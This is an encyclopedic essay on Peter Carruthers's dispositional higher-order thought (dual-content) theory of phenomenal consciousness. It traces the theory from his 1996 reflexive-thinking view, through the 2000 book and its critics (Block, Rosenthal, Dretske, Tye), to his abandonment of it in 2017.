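# Peter Carruthers's dispositional higher-order thought theory of consciousness

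## The debate of the 1990s and Carruthers's first theory

The dispositional higher-order thought theory is an account of phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to be in a mental state. A person looking at a ripe tomato perceives that it is red, and there is also something it is like for that person to see the red. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher then at the University of Sheffield, proposed that this conscious feel exists because the perception is available to a part of the mind that can form higher-order thoughts, meaning thoughts about mental states. The theory is called "dispositional" because it requires only that such a thought could occur. Carruthers set the theory out in full in *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000) and rejected it in 2017. It grew out of a dispute in the 1990s about whether science could explain conscious feel, and it replaced a more elaborate theory that he had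 published in 1996.

### Feel and access

Arguments about consciousness often go wrong because people use the word for several things. Ned Block's *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness* (1994, printed in 1995) separated two of them. Block used "phenomenal consciousness" to mean experience. He thought nobody could define it without circularity, and that the best one can do is point to examples such as seeing, hearing and having pains. He called a state access-conscious when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He gave speech the least weight so that the definition could include chimpanzees. The way the tomato's red looks belongs to phenomenal consciousness, while being in a position to conclude that the tomato is ripe, or to tell someone its colour, belongs to access consciousness.

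Phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness normally go together, but Block argued that they are distinct. In one of his examples, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block held that the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The example rests on introspection, as Block admits, and a doubter can reply that the person did not experience the drill until noon.

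Access consciousness is not especially mysterious, since it is defined only by what a state does. How a state feels, its phenomenal consciousness, is harder to explain. Block illustrates this with a proposal by Francis Crick and Christof Koch that synchronised oscillations in the sensory cortex, at 35 to 75 cycles a second, are central to phenomenal consciousness. Such oscillations might explain how the brain represents redness and roundness as properties of one tomato, but nobody could say why they should make red look like anything, or why 110 cycles a second would not have the same effect. The philosopher Joseph Levine had named this difficulty the explanatory gap.

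A reductive explanation tries to close the gap by accounting for feel in terms that do not presuppose it. Carruthers and the rivals he took most seriously all tried to do this in terms of what a state represents and its causal role in the mind. Such an explanation would have to correctly distinguish mental states that feel like something from those that do not, and make it intelligible why a state with that content and role should have a feel. In *Natural theories of consciousness* (1998), Carruthers also wanted to explain why people so readily believe that feels are private, indescribable and knowable with complete certainty.

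Carruthers granted that one can coherently imagine a zombie, a creature with all the right representations but no phenomenal consciousness. He replied that a theory of consciousness only has to identify what phenomenal consciousness in fact is, and need not make zombies inconceivable. Block, by contrast, assumed that phenomenal properties are distinct from any cognitive, representational or functional properties, though he left open that science might one day find a link between phenomenal properties and information processing.

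### The rival theories

First-order theorists hold that a conscious experience is just a representation of the world, or of one's own body, that plays the right role in the mind. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye each published a book defending this view in 1995. On their account, to see a ripe tomato consciously is to be in a state that represents a surface as having a particular shade and that is available to influence beliefs and decisions. The content of this state is analog, meaning finer-grained than our concepts, since we can tell apart many more reds than we have words for. Their main argument is that if you look at the tomato and try to concentrate on your experience of the red, rather than on the red itself, you tend to look harder at the tomato, which suggests that the experience has no further qualities. They likewise treat pain as the representation of a disturbance somewhere in the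 body. They differ mainly over what gives a state its content. Dretske holds that it is the function that evolution or learning has given the state, and Tye that it is whatever the state varies with in normal circumstances.

Higher-order theorists hold instead that a conscious state is one whose subject is in some way aware of being in it. In inner-sense theory, which goes back to John Locke and which David Armstrong revived in 1968, this awareness resembles perception. When someone sees a tomato, the visual system produces a state with the content *red*. An inner faculty then scans that state and produces a second one, just as fine-grained, with a content such as *seems red*. Without the scan, the person would still perceive the tomato's colour, but there would be nothing it was like to do so. William Lycan was the theory's chief defender in the 1990s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia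 of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, he has since abandoned the theory because he came to think that attention to the first-order state is enough to make it conscious, and that attention selects a state without representing it.

David Rosenthal took the awareness to be a thought that must actually occur, so his view is called actualist theory. Seeing the tomato is conscious when the person has a thought that they are seeing something red, and has not arrived at it by conscious inference. Someone who works out while talking to a psychiatrist that they must be angry does not thereby feel the anger. The theory seems to lead to a regress, since the thought would need another thought to make it conscious, and so on. Rosenthal answered that the higher-order thought is normally unconscious. It becomes conscious only when the person introspects, and then there is a third-order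 thought about it. Carruthers's main objection was that a rich visual scene would require a very large number of thoughts.

### Perception without consciousness

A higher-order theory is needed only if perception can also occur without subjective feel. Armstrong's example was a driver who "comes to" after a stretch on automatic pilot, having steered round obstacles without being aware of them. The driver must have seen the road, but may have consciously experienced it and forgotten at once, so the case is not strong evidence of perception without feel.

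Blindsight is harder to explain away. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some people reporting that they see nothing in part of the visual field. In the basic test, an experimenter flashes a stimulus there and asks the patient to guess which of two it was, such as an X or an O, or a horizontal or vertical grating. Some patients guess reliably while insisting that they saw nothing. They can also reach out and grasp objects in the blind region with roughly 80 per cent or more of normal accuracy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2001).

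Blindsight patients, if we take them at their word, lack feel, but they also lack access, because they make no use of the information until someone prompts them to guess. This makes blindsight less clear as evidence about feel than it looks, which was the central point of Block's paper. Several writers had argued that since consciousness is absent in blindsight and the information goes unused, the function of consciousness must be to put information to use. Block replied that the missing access could by itself explain why the information goes unused. To separate feel from access, he imagined a "super-blindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself, so that he suddenly knows there is an X in his blind region without any visual experience of it. No such patient seems to exist, so first-order theorists such as Dretske and Tye can say that an ordinary blindsight state lacks feel simply because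 it is not ready to influence belief.

In the patient known as D.F., by contrast, vision controls detailed movement without any guessing. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed her. When she came out of her coma, her perception of colour and texture was largely intact, but she could not identify even simple geometric figures by their shape.

Milner, Perrett and colleagues published the first case study, *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'*, in 1991. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) describes the design. The experimenters placed an upright disc with a large slot in front of D.F. and set the slot at random angles. When she had to describe or otherwise indicate the angle, her answers bore little or no relation to it. But she had no difficulty putting her hand or a card through the slot, starting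 from an arm's length away, and video recordings showed her hand beginning to turn the right way as soon as it left the start position.

Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A Neurological Dissociation Between Perceiving Objects and Grasping Them*, matched the two tasks more closely. D.F. could not turn a hand-held plaque to match the angle of the slot while keeping her arm still, yet she could put the same plaque into the slot accurately. They also gave her rectangular blocks of equal surface area but different widths. When healthy people reach for an object, they open finger and thumb in proportion to its width before they touch it, and their grip is widest about 75 per cent of the way there. D.F. did this too. But when she had to show a block's width with finger and thumb, without reaching for it, her settings were unrelated to its width and varied widely from trial to trial. These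 results suggest that she should be able to see that a tomato is red without seeing that it is round, and still grasp it accurately.

Her skill had limits. When an experimenter showed her an object and took it away, she could no longer scale her grip to its size after a delay of only 2 seconds, whereas healthy people still can after 30. When she had to fit a T-shaped object into a T-shaped hole, she succeeded on about half the trials. Her errors were almost always of about 90 degrees, as if she could guide her hand by one edge but not by the whole shape.

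Milner and Goodale inferred that the brain has two visual streams, a ventral one for conscious perception and memory and a dorsal one for guiding action, and that D.F. had lost the use of the ventral stream. Other researchers have since questioned how clear-cut her case is. Himmelbach, Boehme and Karnath (2012), in *20 years later*, compared her original data with results from 20 new control subjects of her age. Her grip scaling fell within the normal range, but her card-posting was slightly but significantly worse, and she chose poorer grasp points on pebble-shaped objects. The gap between what she could do and what she could judge was still far larger than in any healthy subject. Brain scans have also revealed damage in her dorsal stream, which the latest scans show on both sides, and she reaches very inaccurately for targets at the edge of her view. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014),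 in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, accept these findings but maintain that the basic dissociation stands.

Thomas Schenk's challenge is more serious. He used a mirror to show D.F. a block that was not where it appeared to be, so that her fingers closed on empty space, and her grip scaling disappeared. Schenk concluded that she had been relying on touch, trial after trial, to make up for poor vision. Whitwell and colleagues reply that grasping at nothing is pantomime, which draws on a conscious percept that D.F. does not have. They point out that healthy people's movements also change in the mirror task and come to resemble deliberate estimates of width. Two of these three researchers devised the two-stream hypothesis, so they are hardly neutral, but the change in healthy subjects favours their reading.

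The anatomy matters little to Carruthers's argument. The argument requires that visual information about shape guides D.F.'s hand while she is unable to report that shape, and so far this has held up. But she is a single patient, and it takes a further step to infer that her perception of shape has no feel from the fact that she cannot report it. Block declined to treat that step as automatic. A first-order theorist can also reply that only perceptions that reach belief and deliberate decision have feel, and that D.F.'s perception of shape never does. Whether this reply explains the difference or only redescribes it became one of the main points of dispute.

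### Reflexive thinking theory

Carruthers published his first developed account of consciousness in *Language, Thought and Consciousness* (1996), a book that mainly argues that people do some of their thinking in natural language. On this view, a conscious thought that the tomato is ripe is, roughly, a sentence in inner speech. Carruthers wanted a single account of consciousness to cover both thoughts and experiences.

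In *Second (-order) steps towards a theory of consciousness*, the book's sixth chapter, Carruthers examined earlier theories by Armstrong, Rosenthal, Daniel Dennett and others, and took elements from them for his own. He organised the chapter around whether the higher-order thought must actually occur or need only be possible, and whether it must itself be conscious. On Rosenthal's view, the thought must occur but need not be conscious. Carruthers settled on a thought that need only be possible but that would be conscious if it occurred.

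Carruthers called his first theory reflexive thinking theory. When someone looks at a tomato, their perception of red is conscious if it is available to a thought such as "I am seeing red". That thought must itself be available to a further thought, such as "I was just thinking about what I see", and so on. Availability is enough at each level, so the person does not need to have infinitely many thoughts. The theory requires only a mind that can regularly think about its own thinking.

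The theory involved language because it required the thinking to be conscious. Carruthers held that in human beings a propositional thought can be conscious only by occurring as an imagined sentence. In the eighth chapter, *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*, he defends the claim that, at least for humans, it is a natural necessity that conscious thinking often involves natural language. Together, the two claims have the odd consequence that whether the sight of a tomato feels like anything to a human being depends on its being available to a kind of thinking conducted in inner speech.

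### Why he revised it

Within two years Carruthers was willing to drop the requirement that the higher-order thoughts be conscious. In a note to the 1998 article he explained that he had been describing the structure of human consciousness in particular, and thanked the philosopher Colin Allen for helping him see that an account of consciousness as such did not need the requirement.

He gave his reasons more fully in the preface to the 2000 book. Because his earlier work was about conscious thinking and the mental architecture behind it, he had arrived at an account of experience "more elaborate than is either necessary or appropriate". In the new version, a phenomenally conscious state is a fine-grained perceptual representation in a short-term memory store that makes it available to higher-order thoughts, whether or not those thoughts would be conscious. Without the requirement that they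 be conscious, the theory no longer tied phenomenal feel to inner speech. Carruthers now argued, against Dennett and against what he called his own earlier temptation, that phenomenal consciousness is independent of natural language and prior to it.

Dropping the requirement that the higher-order thought itself be conscious seems right. The requirement came from the wish to treat thoughts and experiences alike, and nothing about perceptual experiences, such as seeing a tomato, called for it. It also created an awkward problem. If a perception is conscious because it is available to conscious thought, the theory must still explain what makes that thought conscious, and in 1996 Carruthers's answer was that the thought is available to further conscious thought.

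Other philosophers' work gave Carruthers further reasons to write a second book so soon. Dretske and Tye had persuaded him that first-order theories were stronger than he had supposed. Block, along with David Chalmers, who had called consciousness the "hard problem", made him see that he still had to argue that feel could be explained naturalistically at all, which the 1996 book had largely taken for granted. The simpler theory also had to explain how the mere possibility of a higher-order thought could affect how a tomato looks now, even if no such thought, conscious or unconscious, occurs. Carruthers answered that being available to higher-order thought changes what a perception represents, so that a state with the content *red* also comes to have the content *seems red*.

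## The 2000 theory: how availability to thought is meant to produce feel

Carruthers claims that availability to thought changes what a perception represents. This claim depends on an account of how the mind is organised and a theory of what gives mental states their content. He combines the two into an explanation of feel in *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)*, the ninth chapter of his 2000 book.

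### From percept to memory store

When someone looks at a ripe tomato, the visual system sends percepts to at least two short-term memory stores. One, which Carruthers labels N for non-conscious, guides detailed movements such as closing the hand around the tomato. This is the kind of vision that D.F. kept. The other store, C, supplies several systems. Some form beliefs about the world, such as that the tomato is ripe, and another works out what to do. The mind-reading system, which attributes mental states to oneself and others, also draws on C. It can produce a higher-order thought about anything in the store, though it usually doesn't. Because these thoughts don't have to occur, C can hold a whole visual scene at once without overloading the mind-reading system.

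The contents of C are analog, or finer-grained than the perceiver's concepts, but Carruthers thinks that concepts still shape perception. When he took up bird-watching in Scotland, he at first saw only crowds of little grey birds. Once he had learned the species, plovers and dunlins looked so different that he could hardly understand how he had confused them. Because perception is still finer-grained than concepts, the only way to convey the difference between two neighbouring shades of red is to point to samples, which helps to explain why feels seem indescribable.

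In Carruthers's theory, percepts enter a store that many systems can use. He later described this arrangement as global broadcasting, in which a percept becomes available to many brain systems at once. In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, he says that broadcast percepts have feel only if a faculty of higher-order thought is among the systems that receive them. He adds that someone who picks out a tomato for its colour does so because they perceive red, and that the further content *seems red* plays no part in the choice.

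The mind-reading system must also be fairly sophisticated. A person needs to understand that things can seem other than they are, and needs recognitional concepts of experience, which one applies just by recognising the same kind of experience again. Carruthers thinks these concepts come easily to anyone who can already recognise red. They only have to learn that "it seems red" is correct whenever they are inclined to judge "it is red", even when they hold back from that judgement because the lighting is strange.

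### How use can affect content

Carruthers next relies on consumer semantics, the view that what a state represents depends partly on what the systems that use it can do with it. The main alternative is that a state represents whatever normally causes it. Carruthers objects that a percept has too many normal causes. The percept of a tomato varies with the redness of the tomato's skin, but just as reliably with a complicated pattern on the retina. He argues that the percept represents the tomato's skin because the perceiver can use it to direct thoughts and actions at the tomato but not at the retina.

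If use affects content in this way, then giving the mind a new system that uses percepts could change what the percepts represent. Carruthers claims that the mind-reading system does this. Once a person can judge "that seems red" directly from a percept with the content *red*, the percept itself also represents an experience of red. This second content is just as fine-grained as the first, and Carruthers identifies it with feel. Seeing a tomato feels different from seeing a leaf because one percept has the content *seems red* and the other *seems green*.

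But it is puzzling how a thought that has not occurred could explain a feel that is present now. And when someone does think "What a vivid experience!", they presumably think so because the experience already has its feel. Carruthers answers with an example. Someone who believes a forecast that the afternoon will be cold and wet may never separately conclude that it will be wet. Their belief is still a belief in both things, but only because they are disposed to draw that conclusion from it. If they do draw it, the earlier belief is its cause. In the same way, he argues, a percept can have the content *seems red* before anyone thinks about it, and can then cause the thought, even though it has that content only because the perceiver is disposed to have such thoughts.

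In *Conscious experience versus conscious thought*, Carruthers counts only the immediate inferences that a state supports towards its content, because otherwise a percept could have absurd contents such as *ripens in July* or *is Aunt Anne's favourite*. Inferring "it will be wet" from "it will be cold and wet" counts, but the forecast's remoter logical consequences do not, since someone can understand the forecast without being able to work them out.

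The forecast example shows that a disposition can help to fix the content a state has now, but it gives less support to the claim that percepts have dual content. "It will be wet" is part of what the forecaster said, but "that seems red to me" is about the perceiver, and a percept of a tomato's colour might concern only the tomato. The mind-reading system might equally well produce a judgement about the percept while the percept still represents only red. Carruthers saw that he needed evidence from outside the debate about consciousness that an existing state's content can change when a new system starts to use it.

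### Children and inverting spectacles

Carruthers takes one of his cases from child development. According to psychologists such as Henry Wellman and Josef Perner, young children think of seeing as simple contact between a person and a thing, and assume that anyone who sees part of the thing knows all about it. Carruthers cites a 1988 experiment in which children saw a picture of an elephant with everything covered except part of a toenail. They could not guess what it was, so the experimenter showed them the whole picture and then covered it again. When asked what someone who had been out of the room would see, younger children answered "an elephant". Older children understand that seeing reveals only some aspects of a thing and can mislead. Carruthers infers that the mental representation "A sees B" gains a richer meaning as the child becomes able to infer more from it.

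The philosopher Andrew Woodfield suggested instead that the representation means the same throughout and the child simply learns more about seeing. Carruthers replies that developmental psychologists classify children's concepts by what children can infer with them, and that a science's classifications are the best guide to what exists. This reply is not strong, since psychologists could describe the same results as a growth in knowledge. The case also concerns a thought about seeing, whereas the theory requires a change in perception.

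Inverting spectacles seem to provide an example of how the use of a perception can change the way things look. According to Carruthers, people who wear lenses that turn the scene upside down are clumsy at first, but their vision eventually rights itself if they can move about and act. The input to their eyes has not changed, so he attributes the change to the systems that use vision to plan and control action. The effect persists while the wearer sits quietly thinking of something else, which suggests that dispositions to act are enough to sustain it.

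Researchers dispute how far vision rights itself when people wear inverting spectacles. Sachse, Beermann and colleagues (2017), in *The world is upside down*, describe a long series of experiments at Innsbruck that support Carruthers's version. For the first few days, participants saw everything upside down and made mistakes such as holding a cup the wrong way up to be filled. By the fifth day, objects would turn upright when participants traced them with their hands, and from the sixth day vision stayed upright. When they took the spectacles off, the world looked upside down for a few minutes. But George Stratton, who devised the first such experiment in the 1890s and reported moments of upright vision, thought the adjustment was only an illusion. Other people have worn inverting spectacles for up to ten days and learned to ride a bicycle in them without ever seeing the world upright. Most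 also judged bumps and hollows from shading as if the picture were still upside down.

Even if vision does right itself, consumer semantics may not be the reason. In a note in *Phenomenal concepts and higher-order experiences*, Carruthers concedes that the systems controlling movement might send signals back to the visual system and change how it processes its input. The percept would then change because of how the brain produces it, not because of how other systems use it. Either way, inverting spectacles would show only that one content about the world can replace another, not that a percept can begin to represent itself as well. Dual content therefore remains a hypothesis that Carruthers has to justify by what it explains.

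### What dual content explains

Carruthers accepts the first-order theorists' observation that trying to attend to your experience of a red tomato only makes you look harder at the tomato, and says that his theory predicts it. The same state has the contents *red* and *seems red*, and both concern the same redness, so attending to the experience reveals no further quality. The theory still distinguishes two kinds of subjectivity. Every perceiving creature has a partial view of the world, limited by its senses, but if its experiences have both contents, the experiences themselves also appear a certain way to it.

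Pain looks like an exception. People know that a tomato can seem red without being red, but they do not ordinarily distinguish between being in pain and seeming to be in pain. If percepts acquire their second content from a grasp of that distinction, pains should have no feel. Carruthers accepted that the distinction does apply to pain, because people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. But he thought this did not solve the problem, since many people never hear of phantom limbs and presumably still feel pain.

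Carruthers's own answer is that children come to understand that they have privileged access to their pains, since only the child can feel the child's pain, whereas anyone can look at the tomato. The child can then distinguish the pain, as a property of part of the body, from the feeling of it, and this gives the state its second content. Carruthers regards this insight and the distinction between being and seeming as two ways of recognising that people have access to their own perceptual states that others lack. He accepts that a child might reach one before the other, so colours could begin to feel like something before pains do, or the other way round. He sets aside the intuition that all experiences must become conscious together because he thinks nothing supports it. His answer is consistent, but it makes the feel of a pain depend on understanding that pain is private, which is hard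 to believe when pain seems so immediate.

Dual content also explains why people can imagine zombies and inverted colours. A person who has the concept *seems red* can drop its connection with red things and keep only the ability to recognise "this experience" when it occurs. This purely recognitional concept has no definition, so it has no connection with any physical fact or causal role. The person can therefore wonder without contradiction whether other people seeing a tomato have the experience that he or she has when seeing grass, or whether a creature could perceive red without having this experience.

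Carruthers argues that being able to conceive of zombies does not show that they are really possible. People can reportedly learn to sort very young chicks by sex by handling them, without knowing what they are detecting. He imagines Mary, who sorts chicks into As and Bs this way without knowing that the As are male. She can conceive of a chick that is physically identical to an A but is a B. She would be wrong to conclude that being an A is not a physical property, because it is the property of being male. Likewise, he holds that a creature with all the right dual contents could not be a zombie. He adds that any explanation of feel, including his own, will seem to leave something out, because purely recognitional concepts have no connection to anything in the explanation.

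This defence works equally well for other theories that explain feel in terms of representation, so it protects dual content without giving any reason to prefer it. Carruthers tries to supply a reason by asking how purely recognitional concepts are possible. When you think "this experience again", you seem to be aware of the experience you are recognising. If the experience triggered the thought without this awareness, you would be judging blindly. The content *red* makes you aware only of redness, so he concludes that you need another content that presents the experience. The only other candidate he sees is qualia, meaning intrinsic qualities that represent nothing, and he rejects those.

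The argument relies on an introspective impression that might be mistaken. As Carruthers himself points out, it also leaves a first-order theorist free to accept that *seems red* contents explain how we recognise our experiences, but deny that they make the experiences feel like something.

### One state or two

Inner-sense theory also explains feel through fine-grained representations of experience, and one critic called Carruthers a "closet introspectionist". He happily accepted the label because he thought his version avoided the drawbacks of an inner sense. The main difference is that inner-sense theory requires two states where his requires only one.

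If an inner sense produced a second state representing the first, the two could conflict. Carruthers argues in *HOP over FOR, HOT theory* that the outer senses sometimes go wrong, as when odd lighting makes a red surface look orange, and that an inner sense should sometimes go wrong too. It might register *seems orange* while the visual system registered *red*. The person would then spontaneously judge that a tomato is red and also say that it seems orange to them. The inner sense might even produce *seems orange* when the person was seeing no colour at all. Nothing like this appears to happen, and the combinations of judgements are barely coherent. On Carruthers's theory such mismatches cannot arise, because a single state has both contents and the content *seems red* derives from the content *red*.

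Carruthers also objects that an inner sense would have to scan physical events in the brain and work out from them which experience was taking place. Its sensitivities would surely affect the result, just as the eye's sensitivities affect how the world looks. Introspection should then reveal qualities of experience beyond those of the tomato, but it does not. He also doubts that an inner sense would have evolved, since it would take substantial resources to build and has no obvious use, whereas the ability to think about other minds has clear social benefits.

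A defender of inner-sense theory could reply that the inner sense is very reliable, or that its errors are hard to notice. But either reply adds an assumption, whereas Carruthers's theory explains the absence of mismatches by having a single state carry both contents. Carruthers gets this advantage only if consumer semantics gives percepts a second content, a claim inner-sense theory does not need because its scanner produces the second representation directly.

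### Circularity and the heat-watchers

Carruthers raised two objections to his own theory. One is that it resembles the explanation, mocked by Molière, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep. On the theory, a person thinks "What an interesting experience!" because the experience has the content *seems red*, and it has that content partly because it tends to cause such thoughts.

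Carruthers replies that explanations of this form are often good ones. Learning that someone fell asleep because they had drunk something soporific is informative, since they might have fallen asleep for another reason. It fails to explain anything only when the question is why opium causes sleep at all. He adds that the content *seems red* is more than a tendency to produce one kind of judgement. The state also represents red, is normally caused by red things, and is fine-grained enough to support any number of judgements about experience. He concedes that the theory does not explain why people make such judgements at all, and that a believer in qualia would have an advantage here if qualia existed.

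Carruthers's reply removes the circularity from the explanation of particular thoughts, but it is less successful as an account of feel. A non-conscious percept can also represent red, be caused by red things and be fine-grained. The conscious percept differs in being available to higher-order thought, so the theory must still explain why that availability should feel like anything. Carruthers answers that the availability gives the percept a content about experience, and that feel consists in having such a content. The point about soporifics gives little help to someone who does not already find that identification plausible.

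The other objection is that use may have less effect on how things look than the theory requires. Suppose a device in the eyes turns heat into shades of grey, so that the hotter an object is, the whiter it looks. The wearer learns what the device does and begins to form beliefs about heat directly from what they see. Intuitively, hot things still look white to them. But if use determines content, the percept should now represent heat, and its feel should change.

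Carruthers sees no difficulty as long as the wearer can still recognise white. They judge "white" immediately and infer "hot" from that, and only immediate inferences affect content. The case is harder if the wearer has lost all colour concepts, or has worn the device from birth and only ever used vision to recognise heat. Here Carruthers no longer shares the intuition that the experience would be the same. If someone secretly removed the device, he suggests, a person dressed in white would seem to the former wearer to be glowing with heat. But he also offers a way to keep the original intuition, which is that the percept may still have the content *white* if it would have prompted the judgement "seems white" had the wearer not lost their colour concepts.

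These replies let him accept either verdict about the heat-watcher. He admits that choosing between them would probably require a full theory of content, which he does not offer, and says he needs to claim only that some aspects of perceptual content depend on use. The retina example makes that modest claim reasonable. But his theory also requires that use can add the particular content *seems red*, which is difficult to test without a fuller theory of content.

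### A new name

Carruthers's explanation of feel had come to depend on contents that a percept already has, but the word "dispositionalist" drew attention to thoughts that might never occur. In the 2004 chapter on inner sense, he wrote that the view "might equally be called a 'dual-content theory'". He also classed it there as a theory of higher-order perception, because it explains feel by perceptual contents that represent experience, though it posits no separate organ to produce them. He adopted the new name in a collection of essays, Carruthers (2005), which included the chapter "Dual-content theory: the explanatory advantages".

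## Critics, replies and Carruthers's change of mind

Rosenthal and other critics denied that a mere disposition to have a thought could make a perception conscious, while first-order theorists saw no need for the content *seems red*. Carruthers never conceded Rosenthal's point, but in 2017 he agreed with the first-order theorists that this content was unnecessary.

### Must the thought occur?

Carruthers preferred a disposition largely because actual higher-order thoughts would demand too much of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of looking down on a city from a high window. You seem to be conscious of trees, roads, moving cars, pedestrians and the colours of the sky all at once. On Rosenthal's theory, you would need either a separate higher-order thought about each detail or a few immensely complicated ones. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and these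 thoughts would only repeat information that the visual system already holds.

Rosenthal can answer that experience is less detailed than it seems. Josh Weisberg and David Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, point out that we can take in many things as a group. Someone may be aware of a dense grove of trees at the edge of their view without making out its colours and shapes. People are also surprised by how little detail they see outside the centre of their gaze, and in experiments on "change blindness" they often miss fairly significant changes to a picture in front of them. If we represent many details only when we need them, a modest number of thoughts might be enough.

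These findings weaken the overload argument without defeating it. A person who misses a change may have experienced the picture in full both before and after, but failed to compare the two. Even what we attend to can be very rich, as when someone takes in the colours and textures of a Van Gogh. But nobody knows how many higher-order thoughts such an experience would require, or how many the brain can support. The argument therefore shows that the dispositional theory requires less of the brain than Rosenthal's, but doesn't establish that Rosenthal's requires too much.

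Rosenthal argued for his theory partly with an example about wine. Most wines taste much the same to a beginner, but after a course in wine-tasting they taste richer and more varied. Rosenthal thought this was because the student had gained new concepts for their experiences. He argued that if new higher-order concepts can change how wine tastes, it is reasonable to think that higher-order thoughts are responsible for the feel of experiences in general.

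Carruthers made two objections. The first was that showing what causes an experience to have a certain feel does not explain what having a feel consists in. The second was that Rosenthal had misdescribed the example, because "smooth" and "fruity" are concepts of the wine, not of the experience of drinking it. Learning them changes which wines seem similar to the taster, which changes the feel. The second objection seems right. It also fits first-order theories rather well, since on this account a large change in feel comes entirely from a change in how the taster represents the wine.

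Carruthers added that an actualist could explain the feel of experience only by adopting consumer semantics. But according to consumer semantics, a percept gets its content from what the mind-reading system is disposed to do with it, so the actualist would have no further reason to insist that higher-order thoughts actually occur.

Rosenthal's main objection to the dispositional theory was that being disposed to think about a state does not make anyone aware of it. Weisberg and Rosenthal point out that, similarly, being disposed to see something does not mean that you see it. They also ask readers to notice the feeling in their left foot. Readers were already disposed to become aware of that feeling, but it may well not have been conscious before they were asked. Carruthers therefore has to explain which dispositions make a state conscious, and why.

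Carruthers specifies which dispositions count. A sensation is conscious if it is already in the memory store that supplies the mind-reading system, but not if attention has to put it there first. This criterion is definite, but nobody can test it by introspection, because looking for the feeling in your foot, for example, would put that feeling in the store.

It is harder to explain why such a disposition should amount to awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies on Carruthers's behalf. The first is that people are aware of many things they have never thought about, such as the fact that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, because they would agree at once if asked. This does not help much, because there is nothing it is like to know about the zebras before the question comes up, and the theory has to explain what experience feels like. The second is that the disposition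 gives the percept the content *seems red*, and this content, which is already there, makes the person aware of the experience. This reply does answer the question, but only for someone who accepts dual content.

Mark Rowlands in 2001 and David Jehle and Uriah Kriegel in 2006 raised a related objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that the theory cannot explain why feel is categorical. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, but its shape is categorical, a matter of how the glass is now. The feel of seeing red seems more like the shape. If the content *seems red* consists in a disposition to cause certain thoughts, then identifying feel with that content makes feel a disposition too.

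The encyclopedia replies that Jehle and Kriegel's objection assumes that experiences have intrinsic qualia, which is in dispute. This reply is a little hasty, since one can think that a feel is wholly present now without holding any theory about qualia. But the encyclopedia also replies, fairly, that on Tye's first-order theory a percept has feel because it is poised to affect belief and reasoning, and being poised is also a disposition. Any theory that explains feel partly by causal role faces the same difficulty, so the objection gives no reason to prefer a first-order theory to Carruthers's.

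### Block and the thought about nothing

In Block's example, a person notices the noise of a drill at noon, but Block thought the person had already been experiencing it. The case is much like that of the left foot. Rosenthal has to say that the noise had no feel until the person had a thought about hearing it. Carruthers can accept Block's description if the sound was in the right memory store all along. On this example, the dispositional theory is closer to Block's view than to Rosenthal's, the other main higher-order theory.

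Carruthers and Block still disagree about how far feel and access can separate. Carruthers distinguishes a state's availability for reasoning, decision and speech from its availability to higher-order thought. He believes that in humans the same percepts are available in both ways, but that in principle a percept could be available in only one, and that only availability to higher-order thought matters for feel. He therefore agrees with Block that there could be feel without access in the ordinary sense, but denies that a percept could have a feel if no faculty of higher-order thought could reach it. The drill example cannot settle this disagreement, because the person did eventually notice the drill.

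In 2011 Block published a different argument, about higher-order thoughts whose objects do not exist. Rosenthal had accepted that such thoughts occur, citing dental patients who report pain during drilling although the relevant nerves are dead. Apparently their fear, together with the noise and vibration, leads them to think they are in pain. Once the dentist explains this, they feel only the vibration. Rosenthal concluded that the patients really did have a conscious experience of pain, because the thought alone was sufficient for one.

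Block asked which of the patient's states is the conscious one. According to Rosenthal, a conscious state is a state that one is aware of being in. The pain can't be the conscious state because there is no pain, and the thought about the pain can't be either because the patient has no further thought about that thought. So there is something it is like for the patient, although the patient is in no state that meets the theory's condition for being conscious.

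Block's targets were theorists such as Rosenthal, who treat the higher-order thought as a separate state that is sufficient for experience. His argument does not apply to Carruthers's theory, in which one percept carries both contents, so *seems red* cannot occur without *red*. Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, accordingly lists the theory in the ninth chapter of Carruthers's book among those that do not treat the conscious state and the awareness of it as independent. Carruthers could say that the frightened patients did have a percept of pain and that it misrepresented the tooth, much as pain in a phantom limb misrepresents the body. This reply gives him an advantage over Rosenthal but not over first-order theorists, who could say the same.

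### What first-order theories were supposed to lack

The first of Carruthers's two main arguments against first-order theories was that a percept representing only green could not ground the purely recognitional thought "this experience again". In *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*, he considered three ways a first-order theorist might respond.

Dretske said that people recognise their experiences indirectly, by recognising the colour. "This experience" would then mean "my experience of this green". Carruthers objected that such a concept is not purely recognitional, because it is defined in terms of experience and greenness. It could not explain why people can coherently wonder whether *this* might have occurred without being an experience of green, or without being an experience at all.

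Brian Loar suggested that an experience might cause the judgement directly. Carruthers dismissed this view as judging blindly. He thought Rosenthal's theory had the same defect, because on that theory experiences also cause thoughts without any perceptual awareness of the experiences to guide them.

The remaining option, which Carruthers thought sometimes tempted Tye, is to use contents like *seems green* to explain recognition but not feel. All fine-grained percepts would then have feel, but we could recognise only some of them. Carruthers found this very hard to accept, because it would give feel to perceptions that their subjects cannot be aware of, such as those that guide D.F.'s hand.

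Carruthers's second argument, which also relied on D.F., was that first-order theories cannot explain why only some percepts have a feel. First-order theorists answered that her perception of shape has no feel because it never reaches thought. But a percept of green might guide a hand, or it might lead to the thought "I will pick up the green one". Carruthers accepted that thinking and acting are very different, but he saw no reason why that difference should produce a feel in one case and not in the other. He argued that simply declaring feel to be availability to thought asserts an identity without explaining it. He made the same complaint about Rosenthal's theory, on which the percept stays as it was and a thought about it is merely added.

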